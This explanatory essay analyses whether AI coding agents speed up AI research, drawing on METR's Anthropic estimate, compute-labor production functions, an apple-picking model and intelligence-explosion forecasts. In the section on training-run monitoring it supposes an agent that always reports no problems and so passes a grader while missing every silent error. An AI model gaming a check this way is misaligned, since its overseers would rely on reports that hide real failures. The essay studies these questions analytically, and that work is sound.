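A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, credited self-improvement for the company's faster pace of releases. The two statements are compatible, because a company can release models more often without improving them faster. Two models a year that each gain six points on a test add up to the same progress as four that each gain three. Automation could well shorten the work of preparing a release, such as running evaluations and fixing software, before it improves the models themselves.

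### Where the extra code gets stuck

A team's code output can grow much faster than its research progress. For example, a team might be able to write the code for two experiments a week and have enough GPUs and analysis time to complete three. If agents let it write the code for eight, its code output quadruples, and AI may write all of it, but the team completes only three experiments. If it was already running its two most promising ideas, the third will on average contribute less than they did, so progress rises by less than half.

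Something like this has happened at Anthropic, where people now have trouble reviewing code as fast as Claude produces it. The staff also come up with far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue. Automated review may help somewhat. Claude now checks every proposed code change. Anthropic ran this check on its past code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of its website, claude.ai, but the company doesn't say how many false alarms the check raised. Some OpenAI researchers complain about "AI slop", careless output that somebody has to sort through.

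Compute is another limit. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the number of GPUs assigned to them for reinforcement learning fell by 59% within a week. Over the same week, other models gained about 85% as many GPUs as Astra lost. Researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting. When experiments are already waiting for compute, an agent that writes code faster mostly makes the queue longer, unless it also helps people choose better experiments or use less compute for each.

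People still make most of those choices. Planning was a minimal share of the agents' work at OpenAI, and Anthropic has some new evidence on how well Claude would plan. When a researcher had taken a detour, a judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion in 64% of comparisons. As a check, Anthropic ran the same test on 127 cases in which the researcher had made a strong choice, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A team that always followed the model would therefore probably do worse than one that ignored it.

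People's advantage in ideas may be starting to shrink. The Rundown AI reports that the OpenAI staff interviewed for the November report credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage. These are recollections about a few ideas, and a researcher who has discussed a problem with an agent for a week may find it hard to say who thought of the solution.

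### Has progress itself sped up?

None of these measures shows whether models are improving faster. Outsiders have examined that question closely once, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about 15 interviews with staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

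METR's main estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's score has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate depends on the method, and other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4 times. Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The estimate doesn't cover the open-ended research that agents struggle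 with most.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, since better hardware, more compute and more staff can also speed up progress. In the simplest reading, the rate of progress rose by 0.9 times its old level, with AI contributing about 0.7 and everything else about 0.2. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR found no decisive evidence for the cause.

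Claude's leadership of whole research tasks can't explain why the acceleration began in late 2025. Claude still led less than 1% of Anthropic's research work in February 2026, and a gain in research takes months to show up in a finished model. Claude's help with smaller pieces of work could explain it. METR thinks other factors probably played a part in late 2025.

Readers can't check most of this reasoning because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but it says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

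In August, Anthropic publicly described the speedup from AI as significant but still short of a doubling. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same document was slightly less modest, giving a central estimate just under 2 and saying it was plausible that the company had passed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the document's indicators. "About 2" would have been a more informative summary, because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

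Even if all these estimates are right, the gains are smaller in the measures closer to AI progress. Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code as in 2024, its researchers thought in March that they produced four times as much as they would without AI, and its models improve about twice as fast as before. The three figures have different starting points, so the ratios between them mean little. Still, no one could have worked out how much faster the models were improving by looking only at the increase in merged code.

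OpenAI and Anthropic have recently begun to publish another measure of progress, their pretraining loss. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's loss history in November, and Anthropic released its own in December. The loss falls over time at both companies. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that pretraining loss measures how well a model compresses text before reinforcement learning begins. Writing more code can't raise or lower it, and it helps researchers predict how strong a model will be after pretraining.

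Pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning, including much of its skill as an agent. The loss also falls when a company trains a larger model on more data. Finding out whether AI assistance has made the loss curve steeper would require knowing how much compute went into each point on it.

### Is research code different from the companies' other code?

None of the three companies has published a proper comparison between its research teams and its other engineers. OpenAI comes closest, reporting that agent use is growing faster among its researchers than in its other teams. But that may be because researchers started from a lower level or have larger budgets. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, so the figure doesn't isolate the people who write experiments.

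According to Anthropic, Claude writes over 80% of the company's merged code, and 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included. This is weak evidence that Claude writes a larger share of the short-lived research code than of the permanent software. The higher figure is a public estimate by the company's leaders, while the lower one comes from a count known to miss some of Claude's work, so the difference in methods could explain the whole gap.

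The evidence is better for differences within ML work. Between August and mid-October, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving. Models also did poorly on serving software in Deng and colleagues' test of large changes to ML infrastructure, where every model solved just one of the ten serving tasks.

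The high figure is harder to interpret, because most training runs probably have no serious problem most of the time. If 75% of the monitored runs were healthy, an agent that always reported no problems would be right 75% of the time. It would miss every silent error, and if nobody else noticed the error, the grader could count the task as a success. An agent writing serving code can't succeed this way, because its program has to work.

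Two kinds of ML work at one company differ by 54 percentage points, so an average for ML code would depend mostly on which tasks were included. OpenAI already estimates how long each research task would take a person and whether the agent completed it unaided. If it did the same for the tasks of engineers who build ChatGPT's apps and payment systems, it could find out whether ML research code is unusually easy to automate by comparing tasks of equal length, done by the same models in the same months.

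## What does this imply for the speed of automated AI R&D?

Even if OpenAI made that comparison and found that ML research code is unusually easy to automate, AI might not improve much faster as a result. The argument that easy code leads to rapid progress has three premises: models can do most of the coding, research is slow mainly because coding is slow, and faster research produces models that take over even more of the work.

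Models already do most of the coding for short experiments and can write many kernels, though they struggle with large changes to training and serving systems. It is less clear that coding limits the pace of research. One of the researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 warned that the effect on research could be much larger or smaller than the share of working hours that agents take over. Owen left open how much whole projects would speed up, because compute could run short and extra output on today's tasks might bring diminishing returns. The last premise is the most demanding, since it requires each generation of models to speed up research enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

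### If only the coding gets faster

Under Amdahl's law, the time spent on other work limits how much automated coding can speed up research. Suppose a project takes 100 days of people's work, of which 60 go into writing and debugging code. If agents do the coding ten times as fast, it takes 6 days and the rest still takes 40, so the project takes 46 days and is about 2.2 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time, the other 40 days would remain, so the project could be at most 2.5 times as fast.

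Making the agents another ten times as fast would save only 5.4 more days. To save much more, they would have to shorten the other 40 days, for instance by choosing experiments or interpreting results. If they also did half of that work ten times as fast, the project would take 28 days, making research 3.6 times as fast as at the start.

The calculation assumes people keep working the same way. When code takes almost no time to write, a team may test ten versions of an idea instead of spending a week deciding which is best, and the 40 days would shrink. They could also grow if people have to review ten times as much code.

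### Adding compute

Testing ten versions of an idea also takes about ten times as many GPU-hours. Economists describe how two inputs combine with a production function, and Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies a common one to AI research:

P = [aL^r + (1 − a)C^r]^(1/r)

P is the pace of progress, L is labor, meaning the cognitive work that people and AI put into research, and C is the compute available for experiments. All three equal 1 today. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much labor counts relative to compute. The number r sets how well labor and compute can replace each other. At r = 1 they are interchangeable. If r is negative, progress has a ceiling however much labor a company adds, and a lower r means a lower ceiling.

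Take a = 0.5, keep compute at C = 1 and raise labor to L = 10. At r = −1, P is 1/(0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5), or about 1.8. As r approaches 0, the formula turns into L^a · C^(1−a), and P approaches the square root of 10, about 3.2. The differences grow with the amount of labor:

| r | Pace with 10 times the labor | With 1,000 times the labor | With unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
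| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| Approaching 0 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling |

Even if research code is easy to automate, that alone would not raise L to 10, because L also includes choosing experiments and interpreting them. In the 100-day project, coding ten times as fast let the same people do about 2.2 times as much research work. With L = 2.2 and no extra compute, progress speeds up by a factor of about 1.4 at r = −1 and 1.5 as r approaches 0. Instant coding would raise the factor only to 1.6 as r approaches 0.

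METR's rough figures for Anthropic imply that AI has sped up progress there by about 70%, slightly more than the estimate above. Agents may be helping with more than code, or compute may be less scarce than these values of r imply, but METR's estimate is too uncertain for us to tell.

### How scarce is compute?

Nobody knows the value of r. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the most direct attempt to measure it, using data on staff, pay and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in those years. If companies respond to such a change by buying far more compute per employee, compute and researchers are probably good substitutes.

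As computing became cheaper relative to pay, the companies spent a growing share of their money on it. The resulting estimate of r is about 0.6, which would mean there is no ceiling. But the largest training runs grew faster than computing costs fell, so an experiment at close to full size became more expensive relative to pay, and companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, they found almost no substitution. In that case r is very negative, and extra researchers add almost nothing without extra experiments.

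We can't tell from the data which version is right, because there are only 27 yearly observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a later Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 R&D compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs. The two figures are far apart, though they may define research differently. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that if the ratio changed over time, the result for near-frontier experiments could be badly wrong.

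Epoch AI had no good estimate of r for AI research, so it used one from American manufacturing, about −0.4. In a passage that Forethought quotes, Epoch argued that this value would make a runaway acceleration "fizzle out" before efficiency had improved tenfold. At r = −0.4, even unlimited labor would make progress less than six times as fast as today. Other economic estimates of r range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would limit progress to between about 2 and 100 times today's speed.

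Forethought doubts that these numbers carry over to AI. The numbers come from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas automated research could multiply labor by thousands. They also describe the effect of hiring more factory workers, but AI researchers could become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed how fast progress would be if an AI company kept the same number of employees but all of them were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times as fast, which is slightly above the ceiling for r = −0.4.

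More efficient algorithms also let a company run more experiments on the same chips, as Eth and Davidson (2025) note in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* Skeptics answer that the experiments that matter are those close in size to the largest models, which keep growing. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argues that the algorithmic improvements that help large models most also take the most compute to find and confirm. Forethought replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. This is good evidence against an extreme bottleneck, but rapid hiring over the same period could have hidden a moderate one.

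A commenter on the article's Alignment Forum version, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, objects to how both sides use the formula. The commenter imagines a world with today's chips but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times as slowly as a typical employee. If Bob set his world's labor and compute to 1 and used r = −0.4, he would conclude that billions of superintelligent machines could never get much beyond five or six times his pace. Today's companies surely outpace Bob by far more than that. The ceiling depends on whether companies are already short of labor or of compute, and setting both to 1 assumes that the two are in balance.

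Forethought settles on an r between −0.2 and 0. In that range, compute would hardly limit progress at first. Ten times the labor would make progress 2.8 to 3.2 times as fast, and a thousand times the labor would make it 10 to 32 times as fast. If r is closer to −1, compute already limits the first doubling.

### Code that saves compute and code that uses it

The speed of automated AI R&D depends heavily on which code is easy to automate. An agent that writes experiment scripts adds labor, whereas one that speeds up kernels or training software lets the same chips run more experiments, which in effect adds compute.

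The scarcer compute is, the more an efficient kernel helps compared with another batch of scripts. Suppose r is −1 and a company has ten times today's labor but the same compute. Then 25% more labor would speed up progress by about 2%, while software that gets 25% more out of every chip would speed it up by about 22%. If r is close to 0, each would speed it up by about 12%.

Writing experiment scripts faster can even worsen the compute shortage by lengthening the queue for GPUs, and the coding agents need chips too. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as reporting in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI didn't give the share itself, so it may still be small.

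Savings from kernels have a limit, however. If a kernel uses half of what a chip can do, no rewrite can make it more than twice as fast. Better training algorithms have had no such obvious limit so far. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 per year. Doubling the efficiency of every kernel would be a one-time gain worth about nine months of algorithmic progress at that rate.

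Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of episode a growth spurt. AI rapidly improves the part of the process it is good at, until that part can't be improved further or becomes too small a share of total cost to matter. Progress then slows unless AI also gets better at the rest. They expect the largest boosts where checking a result takes few resources, such as in making models run faster, and smaller ones where it takes more, such as in designing new architectures.

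### Picking the low apples first

Tom Cunningham, who led that paper, and Manish Shetty make a similar prediction in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*. Since agents pick the low apples (the easy improvements) faster than people do but can't reach the rest, a company should use them first and switch to people when the next dollar buys equally many apples from either. This happens after an amount of agent effort

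x = (1/r_A) · ln[λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ)r_H)]

λ is the share of apples an agent can reach, and r_A and r_H are the rates at which agents and people pick. (These rates are unrelated to the r in the production function.) Suppose again that an agent can reach 40% of the apples, that r_A = 5 and r_H = 0.5 per month, and that a month of an agent's work costs the same as a month of a person's. The company should then use the agent for 0.36 months, or about 11 days. By then the agent has picked five-sixths of the apples it can reach, which is a third of the whole tree.

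A person would have needed about 25 days to pick as many. Once the agent stops, people pick the remaining apples at the same proportional rate as before, half of what is left about every six weeks. The agent gives the company a head start of a few weeks but doesn't speed up later progress. In most models of automated research, by contrast, progress stays faster because AI either multiplies what each researcher can do or replaces researchers altogether.

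The model also predicts that a second copy of the same agent would add very few improvements, because both copies can find the same ones. Ten copies won't find ten times as many improvements in total, though they may find the easy ones ten times as fast. Each stronger generation of language models can find a new set of improvements, which produces another jump in progress. In practice the jumps would blur together, because companies release models often and every human discovery can make new improvements possible for the agents to find.

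The nanoGPT speedrun provided some evidence for this in early 2026. People had invented the Muon optimizer, which cut training time by 21% and has since been used by several developers for very large models. Two improvements credited to AI were a faster library call (about 1.2%) and a merger of two GPU operations (about 0.9%). Cunningham and Shetty judged that agents at the time could add between a week and a month of professional work before getting stuck. Agents can now get much further, as Claude Fable 5's speedrun result in August showed.

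Cunningham and Shetty think there are few easy improvements in pretraining, where testing whether a change works at full scale is slow and expensive. There should be many more easy ways to get better results from a finished model, for example through better prompts or better software around it, because each attempt costs little. If they are right, agents will improve what companies can do with a given model sooner than they improve the process that creates new ones.

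The model leaves out compute. It also covers only agents working alone, but most of the benefit so far may have come from agents helping people.

### Can the loop keep itself going?

The apple-picking model still allows for runaway progress if the apples each agent picks help the next agent reach even more. In terms of time horizons, each doubling in one generation would have to produce more than one doubling in the next. If the first generation doubles the horizon and each later one achieves 1.2 times as many doublings as the one before, the total passes seven doublings after five generations and progress keeps accelerating. If each achieves only 0.8 times as many, progress slows toward zero, but the total still approaches five doublings, which is a 32-fold increase in the horizon.

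Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out which side of the line AI is on. In their model, a self-sustaining acceleration requires that

(return to research) × (extra research per point of capability) × (capability gained from better algorithms) > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year, and they set the last factor at 6.5. With these values, each additional point on the index would have to raise research output by at least 15%.

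Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in early 2025. If AI quadrupled research output over that period, as Anthropic's staff estimated, each point corresponded to an increase of about 9%. An increase of 15% per point would have required output to rise more than ninefold. Since the staff's estimate is probably too high, the loop looks too weak to sustain itself, though Cunningham and colleagues think it is getting stronger.

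Small changes to the inputs can reverse this result. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient every year, rather than three times. At that rate, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, which is below 9%.

Counting compute pushes the answer the other way. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI estimated that each doubling of research effort on language models has produced almost two doublings of efficiency. But compute makes up roughly two-thirds of that effort. If compute stays fixed, only the remaining third can grow, and when r is 0 the return falls to about 0.6. Ho and Whitfill have little confidence in either figure. For instance, they measured effort by counting papers on language, although language models also rely on ideas from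 computer vision.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) gives two conditions for the loop: AI has to become capable of a growing share of research tasks, and it has to become cheaper to run. If AI only becomes more capable, a company has to spread the same chips over more tasks, and if it only becomes cheaper, the tasks that still need people limit progress. Both kinds of improvement have to outpace the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

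On Tadepalli's central estimates, capability grows more than three times as fast as it needs to, but each doubling of total research effort makes AI only about 2.1 times as efficient, barely above the minimum of 2. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations with different assumptions, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, and the model leaves out the compute that experiments need.

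If efficiency is the weak point, serving code (the software that runs finished models) matters a great deal, because improving it lets the same chips run more automated researchers. Agents have done worse at serving code than at most other kinds of ML code. But smaller and better models also improve efficiency.

### Will the slow parts be automated in turn?

The limits from Amdahl's law hold only as long as people have to do the remaining work. Anthropic gives two reasons to expect a greater speedup. First, it thinks most progress is incremental, so agents could do much of the work that advances the field. Second, even if Claude never learns to choose good problems, the people who choose them can each direct far more work than before.

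But Anthropic also writes that large-scale progress depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how fast a company can run experiments and how many it can run at once. This makes GPUs more important relative to brilliant ideas. If progress consists of thousands of small trials, writing code faster helps only to the extent that there is compute to run them.

Anthropic's other reason is that judgment may be one more skill that models lack at first and later acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. Tadepalli's estimate for capability fits this view, since the share of tasks that need people shrinks fast enough in 85% of the simulations. However, the estimate relies on the trend in METR's time horizons, which may not extend to open-ended research, where there is no automatic grader.

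Learning judgment might also require data that companies don't have. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* quotes Tom Davidson, a researcher who expects rapid progress, as saying "the market economy will find a way". Tom Reed, formerly of the research organization GovAI, disagrees, because an AI would need data to master research in the first place. Skills such as designing experiments or coordinating dozens of projects take people years to learn. A company can create a million coding exercises with automatic tests much more easily than a million examples of research programs that succeeded or failed after two years.

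### What the forecasts assume

Several well-known forecasts start from automated coding. In the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, AI companies first build an AI that codes better than any person, then use it to automate the rest of AI research, and reach superintelligence soon after. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start later, at the point where AI can already do all of AI R&D. Cunningham and colleagues cite two further forecasts, one from a METR study of experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) and one from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic:

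| Forecaster | What would happen | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, August 2025 | Effective compute grows three times as fast by 2029 | 8% |
| Experts, August 2025 | The same | 20% |
| Forethought, 2025 | Effective training compute grows 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware | 10–40% |
| Davidson and Houlden | Over three years of progress in under one year | about 60% |
| Davidson and Houlden | Over ten years of progress in under one year | about 20% |
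| Jack Clark, May 2026 | An AI that could build its own successor exists by the end of 2028 | 60% |

Effective compute is computing power adjusted for how efficiently algorithms use it. If each year training compute grows four- to fivefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute normally takes a little over four years to grow 100,000-fold. Forethought's 10 to 40% is therefore not far from Davidson and Houlden's 60% for a smaller advance. Clark forecasts what an AI could do, and such an AI could exist without progress becoming explosive, because ideas might become harder to find or compute might run out.

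Evidence that models write excellent ML code mainly helps predict how soon companies could fully automate research. It is much less useful for predicting how fast progress would be afterward, which depends on compute and on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Someone could accept that AI will soon write all ML code and still expect progress to be only 1.5 times as fast for several years.

AI companies could run experiments to narrow the disagreement. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper alternative, which is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. Doubling is probably too small a change to be informative, though. With a = 0.5, doubling labor speeds up progress by 33% at r = −1 and by 41% as r approaches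 0, and managers could not reliably judge so small a difference. With ten times the labor, the gains are 82% and 216%. Companies could test this by giving some teams ten times as many AI agents, since few could hire ten times as many researchers for an experiment.
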